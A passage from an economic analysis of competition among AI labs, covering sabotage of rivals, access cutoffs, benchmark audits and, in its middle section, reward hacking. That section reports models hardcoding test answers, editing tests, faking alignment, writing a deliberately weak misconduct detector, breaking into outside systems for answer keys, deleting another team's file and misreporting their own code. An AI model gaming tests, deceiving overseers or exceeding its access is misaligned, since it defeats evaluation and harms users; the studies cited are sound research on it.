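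OpenAI's September table doesn't fit well with the idea that labs care only about rank, since such labs would stretch test conditions most when doing so changed the order. The ARC-AGI-3 harness added 37 points, but Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness was already a record, so the extra points didn't raise its rank. They did let OpenAI announce that Astra had "saturated" the benchmark, which is a claim about an absolute score. On the main version of FrontierCode 1.1, Astra finished 0.2 points behind Claude Fable 5 even with extra instructions, and OpenAI published the result anyway. However, OpenAI may have had little to gain from leaving it out, because FrontierCode was so well known that people would have noticed.

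## Sabotage of rivals

A lab can improve its place in a comparison by making a rival look worse, or by making the rival worse. Sabotage uses a lab's own resources to lower a rival's result rather than raise its own. If investors paid Alder for every point it scored on Ledger, Alder would still have reason to game the benchmark, but it would gain nothing by lowering Birch's score. Clear cases of sabotage would therefore be better evidence of competition between labs than contamination, which can happen without any rivals.

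### Adding harm to the tournament

In the two-player tournament, Alder wins if its score is higher than Birch's. Taking a point off Birch's score helps Alder exactly as much as adding a point to its own. If Alder takes s_A points from Birch and Birch takes s_B points from Alder, Alder's chance of winning is

$$P = G\big((\mu_A - s_B) - (\mu_B - s_A)\big)$$

Alder should keep harming Birch until the marginal cost of doing so equals the value of one more point:

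$$C_s'(s) = (W_1 - W_2)\,g(0)$$

The right-hand side is the same as for effort and gaming, so a larger prize gap leads to more of all three. In the earlier example, with a prize gap of $60 million and 5 points of noise, a point was worth $3.4 million. If it costs s² million dollars to lower a rival's score by s points, each lab spends $2.9 million to lower the other's score by 1.7 points, and each still wins half the time.

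Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, used the risk of sabotage to explain why companies might want to keep pay differences small. Personnel managers often said that equal pay kept the peace among workers. Lazear noted that it might also annoy better workers, but argued that some narrowing of pay is efficient when workers are rewarded for how they compare with each other, because it reduces uncooperative behavior. It also reduces effort, so output rises only if there was enough sabotage to begin with, as Amegashie (2013) points out in *Sabotage in Contests*.

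For example, suppose that neither lab games the benchmark, that sabotage damages the rival's actual model, and that a point of capability is worth $3.4 million to users. With the $60 million gap, each lab adds 3.4 points to its model and loses 1.7 to its rival. Each lab spends $8.6 million, and users get improvements worth $5.7 million from each lab. The best gap is $20 million, at which each lab spends about $1 million and users get improvements worth $1.9 million from each lab. Sabotage that only made the rival's model look worse, as a misleading chart might, would still waste money and mislead customers.

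Sabotage inside companies often consists of not helping colleagues. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics research, describes Microsoft's former practice of grading employees against one another. One engineer reported that people "will openly sabotage other people's efforts", and employees withheld information so that colleagues wouldn't overtake them. A survey of Australian workers found that they helped each other less where promotion was worth more. AI companies could have the same problem if their teams compete for bonuses or computing power, even if the companies never sabotage one another.

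### The strongest rival is the usual target

With three or more labs, a saboteur has to choose which rival to harm. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar average 84%, 82% and 75% on Ledger, each score has 5 points of noise, and only first place is rewarded. Taking a point off Alder's score raises Birch's chance of winning by about 4.9 percentage points, while taking one off Cedar's raises it by only 0.6. Cedar would also gain more by harming Alder than by harming Birch.

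Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in most models and experiments, the most able contestant is usually the main victim of sabotage. Some evidence from sport supports this. Judo referees penalized every illegal defensive move until 2009, when a rule change let fighters make one without penalty. Researchers who compared two world championships found that such moves became more common. Lower-ranked fighters used them more, and higher-ranked fighters were targeted more often.

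The target of sabotage can depend on how prizes are awarded. If every contestant except the last gets a prize, contestants have reason to attack the weakest rival so that someone else finishes last. This could matter for AI labs if, as the OpenRouter data suggest, they need to stay near the leader rather than pass it. A lab about to fall out of the leading group would then have more reason to attack a close competitor than the leader.

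The threat of sabotage also discourages effort. Able contestants may stay out of a contest if they expect everyone to attack them, or hold back early to avoid taking the lead. In one experiment, people who led a three-person contest before the final round suffered more sabotage, and people worked less in earlier rounds because they expected this. Effort recovered when the organizers hid the interim results. A public leaderboard reveals the rankings, so every lab can see which rival to attack.

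### Why a crowded field weakens the incentive

When Birch harms Alder, it also helps every other lab that wants Alder's place. Konrad described this problem in 2000, and both surveys cite it as one of the main reasons to expect less sabotage in large contests.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if N labs are equally good. Suppose that one extra point raises a lab's chance of first place by d. That gain comes equally from its N − 1 rivals. If the lab instead loses a point to sabotage, its chance falls by d, and the other N − 1 labs share the gain equally. The saboteur gets only one share, d/(N − 1), although it paid the whole cost. With 5 points of noise and a first prize worth $60 million more than any other place, the values are:

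| Number of equal labs | Value of adding a point to one's own score | Value of taking a point off one rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.4 million | $3.4 million |
| 3 | $3.4 million | $1.7 million |
| 5 | $2.8 million | $0.7 million |
| 11 | $1.7 million | $0.17 million |

In a field of 11, a lab would need ten schemes to do a little harm to each of its rivals, and each scheme would carry its own risk of discovery. Sabotage that hurts all rivals at once needs only one scheme. As one would expect, an experiment in which each act of sabotage reduced every opponent's output found no effect of the number of contestants on sabotage.

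Arena has become more crowded, as Raman and colleagues found, so by this argument there should be less sabotage there than in a two-lab race. But crowding also makes races closer, and close races seem to encourage foul play. In some British horse races, better horses carry extra weight to give the others a chance. A study of 9,646 races in 2010 found that jockeys were substantially more likely to interfere with other horses in these races than in others. Crowding may therefore discourage sabotage by adding rivals but encourage it by making the race closer, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger on a leaderboard.

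### Experiments

Sabotage is hard to study in real companies because people hide it. In an experiment, researchers can see who sabotaged whom and how much damage it did.

*Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, working paper 2007, published as an article in 2010) reports an experiment in which 160 students, in groups of eight, spent 30 minutes preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Afterwards, each student counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same, and a letter carrier from the US Postal Service later gave an independent assessment.

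Some students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate, and the best worker in the group also won a $25 bonus. In one version of this contest, only the supervisor's assessment counted. In the other, the assessments of the seven other students counted too, so students could improve their own chances by marking their rivals down.

| Average per student | Piece rate | Contest judged by supervisor | Contest judged by supervisor and peers |
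|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus made students work harder when only the supervisor judged them, but when their rivals judged them too, they produced less than students with no bonus. The students could not destroy any envelopes, so output fell only because they did less work. They seem to have done less because they expected unfair treatment. Only 60% of students in this group thought the others would report their output correctly, and the fall disappeared once the researchers accounted for that expectation.

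Almost half of the counts were accurate, and students reported a rival's output as zero in only nine cases. Undercounting carried no penalty, so a student who cared only about money would have reported zero for everyone. Students undercounted better workers more, much as the theory predicts. On average, a student who had produced four more envelopes than the person counting got credit for only three more.

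Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested the effect of the prize gap with 336 students, who did no actual work. In each group of four, one student played an employer and set the total wages and the gap between the winner's pay and the losers'. The other three each chose a level of effort, which raised their own output, and a level of sabotage, which lowered both rivals' output. Both cost them money, and each group played 30 rounds.

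Larger prize gaps increased both effort and sabotage, but by less than the theory predicted. Each 100 units added to the gap raised effort by 11 points rather than the predicted 29, and sabotage by 4 rather than 8. Higher total wages increased effort but did not reduce sabotage, perhaps because working harder both rewarded a generous employer and helped the worker win, while sabotaging less would have made the worker lose more often.

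The wording of the instructions also affected sabotage. In the basic version, which asked students only to choose two numbers, they averaged 9.5 points of sabotage. The average fell to 7.1 when the instructions described an employer and employees and used the word "sabotage". People may find it easier to harm a rival if the act has a more respectable name, such as enforcing a contract. When all four members of a group could message one another, the average fell to 4.4, partly because many groups agreed on equal pay in return for hard work.

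*The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013) examined sabotage in an experiment with 585 participants in France. Groups of three decoded numbers into letters for two minutes at a time over ten rounds, with new partners each round. Everyone earned €1 per round, however well they did. Students in the basic version still chose an average of 5.7 points of sabotage, although it could not earn them anything.

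Participants averaged 23.2 correct answers when they had no information about the others' results and 28.8 when they could see how they ranked. Some groups could then pay five cents to take a point off another member's score, and other groups could pay the same amount to add a point to their own. People used both options, although a higher rank brought them only status.

Participants in groups that allowed sabotage averaged 25.5 correct answers, and sabotage then reduced their average score to 25.1. Compared with groups that saw only the ranking, their average was 3.3 points lower because people worked less and another 0.4 points lower because of sabotage. As with the envelopes, expecting sabotage seems to have done more damage than the sabotage itself.

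The two options cost the same, so the experiment can also be used to compare sabotage with something like gaming. Purchased points raised scores by an average of 0.85, about twice as much as sabotage lowered them. People who followed the sharing argument would produce this pattern, since in a group of three a point off one rival should be worth half as much as a point for oneself. But people may also have used sabotage less because they felt worse about harming someone than about inflating their own score.

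### Withdrawing a rival's access

The best-documented AI cases concern access to models. Leading labs sell their competitors' engineers the same tools they sell to everyone else, and a lab can stop selling to a competitor. Companies usually announce or confirm these decisions, so there is little doubt about what they did, but their motives are harder to establish.

In 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that Anthropic objected to OpenAI's technical staff using Anthropic's coding tools, because its terms prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing products. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models. An OpenAI executive replied that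 it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety", according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*.

Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. This makes the decision to restrict access look less like an attempt to win on leaderboards, because OpenAI could still measure the scores it had to beat. Losing the coding tools may have slowed OpenAI's engineers a little, but OpenAI has its own.

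Earlier that year, Anthropic had restricted access for Windsurf, a company that makes a coding tool, after rumors that OpenAI might buy it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that the possible purchase was a major reason. This restriction is closer to sabotage, because it could have made Windsurf less valuable to a rival that did not yet own it. But a company may also have ordinary commercial reasons not to supply a business that a competitor is about to control.

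In August 2026, OpenAI similarly announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, another coding-tool company. Elon Musk's SpaceX had just bought Cursor for $60 billion, and Musk's companies also make the Grok models. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes OpenAI as saying it "cannot be confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service". OpenAI said another Musk company, X, had broken an earlier contract. It proposed a cutoff date of November 12 and said its agreement with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. A Cursor co-founder said the two companies were trying to resolve the matter.

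Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost earlier that year, so hostility is another possible motive. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage, which people commit for material gain, from punishment and spite. Any of these could explain OpenAI's decision, as could the reason the company gave.

Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Konrad's argument predicts this kind of outcome, in which OpenAI would give up Cursor's business and a third company could win some of it without acting against SpaceX.

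No one has shown that any of these decisions lowered a rival's benchmark score. They affected products and engineers' tools, and companies in many industries refuse to supply competitors even where no public ranking exists.

### Unfair comparisons and hostile votes

A comparison that understates a rival's score is closer to the sabotage in the model. The clearest possible example is xAI's launch graph for Grok 3. But xAI may only have wanted to make Grok look better, and the graph did not change OpenAI's rank on any public leaderboard.

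Criticism of a rival can also be accurate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and Cohere researchers' study of Arena both served a competitor's interests, but customers also learned that some scores were less reliable than they had seemed. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that exposing a competitor's false claims may be a useful form of sabotage, because it informs the public and discourages such claims.

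A lab could in principle harm a rival more directly by manipulating votes to lower the rival's rank, since researchers have shown that people can manipulate vote-based leaderboards. There is much less reason to think that labs have done so. Singh and colleagues, who were highly critical of several large labs in their investigation of Arena, did not accuse any of them of voting against a rival. However, they were looking for other things, and a lab that did this would try to hide it.

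### Rare, hidden or too expensive

Sabotage is the least well supported of the predictions from tournament theory. Researchers have found memorized test questions in models from several leading labs, and they have found dozens of private model variants on Arena. They have no comparable evidence that a lab deliberately lowered a rival's place on a leaderboard.

Secrecy could explain part of the difference. Outsiders can often find traces of gaming by testing a lab's own model, but hostile votes would leave traces mainly in the records of the company that runs the leaderboard. Economists have the same difficulty studying sabotage in ordinary workplaces, which is why much of their field evidence comes from sports, where referees record fouls. A lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that labs don't manipulate votes. It is better evidence about access restrictions and misleading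 charts, because a lab can't easily hide those from the rival it harms.

The more important reason is probably that sabotage is harder and riskier than gaming a benchmark. A lab controls its own training data, and a little training on similar questions may be enough to outscore a better model on some tests. It doesn't control a rival's model or the scoring of an independent benchmark. To harm a rival, it has to break a leaderboard's rules, publish a comparison that the rival can refute, or refuse to sell the rival something and lose the income. It may also face lawsuits or retaliation. In experiments, people sabotage less when their victims can identify them and retaliate. Even if the sabotage succeeds, the rival's other competitors also benefit.

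No one has measured what a lab would spend or risk by sabotaging a rival, so this explanation remains an inference. It suggests that sabotage is more likely where a lab already supplies its rival's tools or computing power, because harming the rival would be easiest there, and where only two labs are competing for first place, because the reward would be greatest.

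## Models that learn to exploit their tests

Models sometimes get around a test by exploiting flaws in its scoring rule instead of doing the task, without anyone at the lab intending it. This is called reward hacking, and it comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that AI developers rely on heavily.

### How training produces the habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of automatic tests.

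Suppose Alder, the invented lab, asks its model for a program that spreads the cost of equipment evenly over its years of use. The tests try three cases, and this program passes all of them:

```
def yearly_cost(price, years):
    answers = {(1200, 4): 300, (5000, 10): 500, (900, 2): 450}
    return answers.get((price, years), 0)
```

If a shopkeeper enters a $2,000 oven with a life of five years, the program returns $0 instead of $400. But the grader gives it the same reward as a correct program, so training makes similar programs more likely.

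Shortcuts can take over quickly on hard tasks. Say that the model takes a shortcut in a share p of its attempts, that shortcuts always pass, and that honest attempts pass with probability h. If training makes the model copy its successful attempts, the share of shortcuts in the next round is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)h}$$

If shortcuts start at 1% of attempts and honest attempts pass 80% of the time, shortcuts make up about 2% of attempts after three rounds. If honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, that share is 17% after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three. Real training is more gradual and also improves the honest attempts, but a rare shortcut still gains most where honest attempts rarely pass.

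Other kinds of grader have flaws too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a reward model (an AI model used as a grader) that OpenAI used in training. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins. The models being trained learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained new models on some of those answers.

### How often models cheat

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 before its release. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder. METR's reviewers may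 have missed some cases of cheating.

Asking o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR ran o3 20 times on one task with each version of the instructions. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. With so few runs, that increase could easily be chance. When METR told the model that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, it still cheated in 70% of runs. METR also pays people to get good scores on its tasks, and it knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

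METR had to find the cheating by hand. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this by creating tasks that a program could not pass if it followed the written description. They took problems from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and changed the tests to contradict the description. If a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. The researchers told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had cheated.

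When one test value in each task was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the smaller LiveCodeBench tasks. To pass, models changed the tests, wrote code that recognized specific test cases, or interfered with how results were compared. In general, more capable models cheated more on SWE-bench, although Anthropic's newer models cheated less than its older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

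Unlike METR, Zhong and colleagues found that instructions could make a large difference. So could letting a model stop and ask for human help. In a second version of the tasks, the tests also contradicted each other:

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3, LiveCodeBench | Over 85% | 33% |
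| Option to stop and ask for help | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for help | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but it also made models worse at the original, solvable problems. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

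Cheating can raise published scores considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. When not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. One model never cheated, while cheating raised some other models' scores by as much as five times. Such uneven inflation can change which model ranks first. The strictest warning reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though warnings made four of the models cheat more.

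The UK's AI Security Institute found lower rates of attempted cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute checks runs by hand so that cheating does not affect the results it publishes. It attributed much of the behavior to how developers train their models, not just to how capable the models are.

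Labs report their own figures in system cards, the technical documents they publish with new models. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model cheated on impossible programming problems 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when instructed not to cheat. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time, or 37.5% with the instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

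In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

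| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two Claude models tie here, but in a quick test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Peralice calls the test very tentative. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate. The low cheating rates of some of the newest models may therefore reflect an ability to recognize tests.

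### From cheating to other misconduct

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that the study used programming environments from the development of Claude. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in those environments. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected.

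The model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misconduct.

Training the model on people's judgments of its answers, a standard remedy, only partly worked. Afterward, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so a lab that checked only conversations could have missed the problem.

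The researchers got much better results by adding instructions during training that presented reward hacking as allowed. The model went on exploiting the graders, but its other misconduct fell sharply. Strict warnings against reward hacking increased misconduct. The researchers think permission helped because it kept the model from learning to connect cheating with lying and sabotage. Anthropic says it uses this method in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

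A follow-up study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, August 2026), tested what might happen if a lab made little effort to prevent cheating. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key. The version before this training never made such attacks.

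This model seemed well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy. The researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research, unlike the model in the earlier study. Learning to reward hack can apparently affect a model's other behavior in different ways. Both experiments made cheating much easier to learn than a careful lab would.

Something similar had already happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to incidents like this one.

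### Who pays for removing the habit

If a lab discovers reward hacking that raises its benchmark score and leaves it in place, the lab is gaming the benchmark, even though nobody taught the model to cheat. Removing the behavior costs money, because the lab has to search its training environments for flaws and monitor the model's attempts. The lab may also lose points it had gained through exploits. Qi and colleagues say that the industry has no general solution and expect the problem to get harder as models improve.

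Suppose Alder and Birch compete on a programming benchmark with the same $60 million prize gap and 5 points of noise as in the earlier two-lab example. Exploiting the tests adds 2 points to each lab's score, and stopping its model from doing so would cost each lab $3 million. If only Alder did this, its chance of first place would fall from 50% to 39%, costing it another $6.7 million in expected prize money.

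Suppose also that Alder's cheating model does $20 million of damage to other people. If Alder expected to bear all of that through lost sales and legal claims, it would spend $9.7 million to prevent it. If it expects to bear less than about 49% of the damage, it does better to leave the habit in place. Without the prize, it would remove the habit as long as it expected to bear more than 15%. Birch faces the same choice. If both labs removed the habit, each would pay only the $3 million and still win half the time.

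Alder might well expect to bear only a small share of the harm. A program that passes its tests can fail months later, after the customer has added code from other models and its own programmers. The harm can also fall on people who never chose the model, such as the team that lost its file in Gray Swan's scenario. Hugging Face was in a similar position, although that intrusion became public and was connected to OpenAI's agents.

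This argument also works without rivals, since paying Alder for each point it scores could give it much the same incentive. Exploits don't always raise a score, however. A lab may gain nothing from a model that cheats if the tests are hidden or reviewers throw out dishonest passes.

The link between rank competition and reward hacking is so far only an inference. These studies compare models, instructions and training methods, but they don't measure how close a lab's rivals were or how much first place was worth when it trained its model. One could test the link by checking whether the same lab tolerates more reward hacking when a rival is close behind, but one would also have to account for how much reinforcement learning the lab had used.

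### Customers who notice

Competition can also push labs to stop their models from exploiting tests. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer whose AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when the tests failed. A customer who sees this can switch to another model. METR found that most of the cheating it saw was easy to notice, and noted that developers have some incentive to fix such behavior because it hurts their users.

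Some customers look for such problems before they buy. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the coding-tool company Cursor built its own benchmark after public scores stopped matching developers' opinions of new models. The page is marketing for Claude, which did well on Cursor's test, but Cursor's decision suggests an inflated public score may not be enough to win an important customer.

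Labs also advertise their models' good behavior. OpenAI called Astra the world's most "aligned" model, meaning the one that best follows the intentions of its developers and users. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 covers reward hacking in training and on impossible tasks, as the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show. Gray Swan's comparison lets labs compete on low cheating rates, and it brought OpenAI and Anthropic favorable headlines, including one from Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

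The two companies' models had the seven lowest rates in that comparison, and the companies also held the top two places on the Intelligence Index in November. So leading labs don't seem to need unusually high rates of reward hacking to stay ahead. But they may have more money to spend on preventing it, and models from labs further behind could cheat more for that reason alone.

Customers can reward a lab only for fixing the problems they can see. METR warns that if a lab penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Fable 5.2 avoided most of the obvious shortcuts in peralice's test, but in some of the remaining cases it misstated the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first believed its account.

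## Audits, penalties and leaderboard rules

Leaderboard operators can punish labs that break the rules, or change the test so that labs gain less from gaming it. In either case, they usually can't see the labs' training data.

### When audits deter cheating

A contestant has reason to break a rule when

$$\Delta P\,(W_1 - W_2) > p\,F$$

Here ΔP is the increase in the contestant's chance of winning, W₁ − W₂ is the prize gap, p is the chance that someone detects the breach, and F is the penalty.

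Suppose two invented labs, Alder and Birch, are equally good. First place on the Ledger benchmark is worth $60 million more than second, and each lab's score has 5 points of noise. Ledger's rules forbid training on its questions, but doing that would add 4 points to Alder's score at almost no cost. Alder's chance of winning would rise from 50% to 71%, which is worth about $12.9 million. If auditors catch one breach in ten, the fine must be about $129 million to deter Alder. If they catch half, about $26 million is enough.

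A leaderboard operator that can't fine a lab can still remove its model. If removal means Alder loses the whole prize, its chance of winning by cheating is 71% × (1 − p), where p is the chance that auditors catch it. Its chance is 50% if it stays honest, so auditors have to catch about 30% of breaches to cancel the advantage of cheating.

In *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank‐Order Tournaments*, Stowe and Gilpatric (2010) studied contests in which one side starts ahead. They found that the leader has more incentive to cheat when audits are rare, and the trailing contestant has more when audits are common.

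In one example of this, Alder now starts 5 points ahead. Auditors check each lab separately, disqualify any lab they catch cheating, and give first place to the other lab unless they have disqualified it too. If each lab has a 5% chance of being audited, both do best to cheat. Birch's cheating would cut an honest Alder's lead to one point, and in a race that close, cheating is worth $9.3 million to Alder. It is worth only $7 million to Birch, which would be 9 points behind a cheating Alder if it stayed honest and 5 points behind if it cheated too.

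With a 30% chance of an audit, Alder does best to stay honest, because it has a 76% chance of winning without cheating, and cheating would put that at risk. Birch has less to lose and still gains $4.3 million by cheating.

A 46% chance of an audit is needed to deter Birch, but 15% is enough to deter Alder. Stowe and Gilpatric proved more generally that an organizer can prevent all cheating at lower cost by auditing the leader less often. When the organizer can't afford to prevent all cheating, they recommend auditing both contestants or neither. If auditors choose labs separately, a lab that cheats can hope they will disqualify its rival and miss its own breach. In the evenly matched race, a lab that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too unless the chance of an audit is at least 25% with separate audits, or 18% with joint ones.

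More frequent audits may work better than harsher penalties. Stowe and Gilpatric cite experimental evidence that contestants respond more to the chance of an audit than to the size of the penalty.

### Giving the prize to the best honest contestant

Curry and Mongrain (2007) showed in *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* that giving a disqualified winner's prize to the best contestant who didn't cheat reduces the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

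Suppose Alder and Birch are level again, each with a 35% chance of an audit. If first place stays empty after a disqualification, the labs could settle into both being honest or both cheating. When both are honest, neither would gain by cheating. When both cheat, each wins 32.5% of the time, and a lab that switched to honesty would win only 29%. If first place passes to an honest runner-up instead, the lab that switched would win 54% of the time, so both labs cheating would no longer be stable.

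Curry and Mongrain also recommend monitoring the winner more than the loser. A lab that cheats and still loses has no first prize to give up, so auditing it deters little. This recommendation is compatible with auditing the early leader less, because a trailing lab that cheats its way to first place becomes the winner.

Prizes for places below first can also deter cheating. If second place is worth $20 million and first place $80 million, the gap is still $60 million, but a disqualified lab gets neither prize, so the detection rate needed to deter cheating falls from 30% to about 20%. In Lazear and Rosen's model, money that a contestant gets whether it wins or loses has no effect on effort, but here it reduces cheating because a lab that cheats can lose it.

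When a leaderboard operator removes a model, every model below it moves up a place. But the operator can't transfer the customers and publicity that the removed model has already gained.

### How much to forbid

A complete ban on gaming can increase it. Gilpatric and Reiser (2017) argue in *Why Zero Tolerance of Misconduct Is Undesirable in Contests* that tolerating some misconduct can reduce the total amount.

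Suppose practice problems would add 2 points to either lab's Ledger score, training on the real questions would add 4, and the gains can't be combined. Auditors check each lab 20% of the time. If the rules forbid both methods, either one risks disqualification, so both labs train on the real questions for the larger gain. If the rules allow practice problems, both labs use them and gain 2 points safely. Training on the real questions would then add only 2 more points and risk disqualification, so neither lab does it.

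This advantage disappears when enforcement is strong. With a 35% chance of an audit, a complete ban would prevent all gaming, while the lenient rule would still leave 2 points of it. Gilpatric and Reiser describe a similar tradeoff for an organizer who doesn't know how much contestants can gain from misconduct. More tolerance reduces misconduct when the potential gain is large and increases it when the gain is small.

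*Optimal Contest Design When Policing Damaging Behavior* (2023) gives a reason to treat the two methods differently. In its model, inspectors measure misconduct imperfectly, so even a contestant within the limit might be disqualified. The best policy tolerates some misconduct if that misconduct also produces something valuable, and none otherwise. A shopkeeper may benefit from the bookkeeping a model learns from practice problems, but not from memorized answers.

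Zero tolerance of contamination would be hard to apply, however. OpenAI found signs that all three leading models it examined had been trained on problems from SWE-bench Verified, though this may have been unintentional. A strict operator might have had to remove every major lab. *Optimal Contest Design When Policing Damaging Behavior* also suggests keeping the prize small when a contest isn't worth policing, which gives contestants less reason to cheat but also leads them to do less useful work.

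### Who should pay the penalty

The person who decides to cheat may not be the one who is punished. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, Wu and Bayer (2025) studied teams of a contestant, who does the work, and a manager, who takes a share of the prize. Both say whether they want to cheat, and the team follows one of them at random. If only the contestant pays the fine, the manager has a strong incentive to choose cheating.

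Making the manager pay part of the fine discourages the manager but makes cheating cheaper for the contestant. In theory, this reduces cheating when fines are high and can increase it when they are low. In Wu and Bayer's experiment, shared liability reduced cheating when fines were high but did not increase it when they were low, even in two extra versions with still lower fines.

At Alder, an executive might make first place on Ledger a goal and leave a researcher to choose the training data. If Alder dismissed only the researcher after a scandal, the executive would still have reason to set similar goals. Leaderboard operators can't decide whom a lab punishes, but a written statement from a senior manager would make it harder to blame a junior employee.

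### Giving every model the same practice

An audit can't justify penalties for conduct that the rules allow, and most benchmark rules allow training on questions similar to those on the test. Chen and colleagues therefore examine a change to the test called tune-before-test, in which the operator trains every model on the same practice material before scoring it.

In the earlier example with a $9 million first prize, Birch could pass Alder for just over $2 million and gain $5 million, so the race never settled. If shared practice raised Birch's cost to $5 million, the labs would stop gaming and the leaderboard would rank them by capability.

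Practice raises the overtaking cost because it has diminishing returns. The curves Chen and colleagues fitted to their Qwen2.5 models relate performance to the logarithm of one plus the number of training steps, so a model has to multiply its practice to keep improving. The first 18 steps multiply that quantity by 19. A model that has already had 3,000 steps would need about 54,000 more to multiply it by 19 again.

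On Winogrande, the pronoun test, the estimated number of training steps needed for the easiest change of places rose from 18 to 384,668 after the operator had given every model 3,000 steps. At eight examples per step, that is a rise from 144 examples to about 3.1 million. The new estimate is higher than the simple logarithmic calculation gives, probably in part because the larger models also learned more from the training that all the models received.

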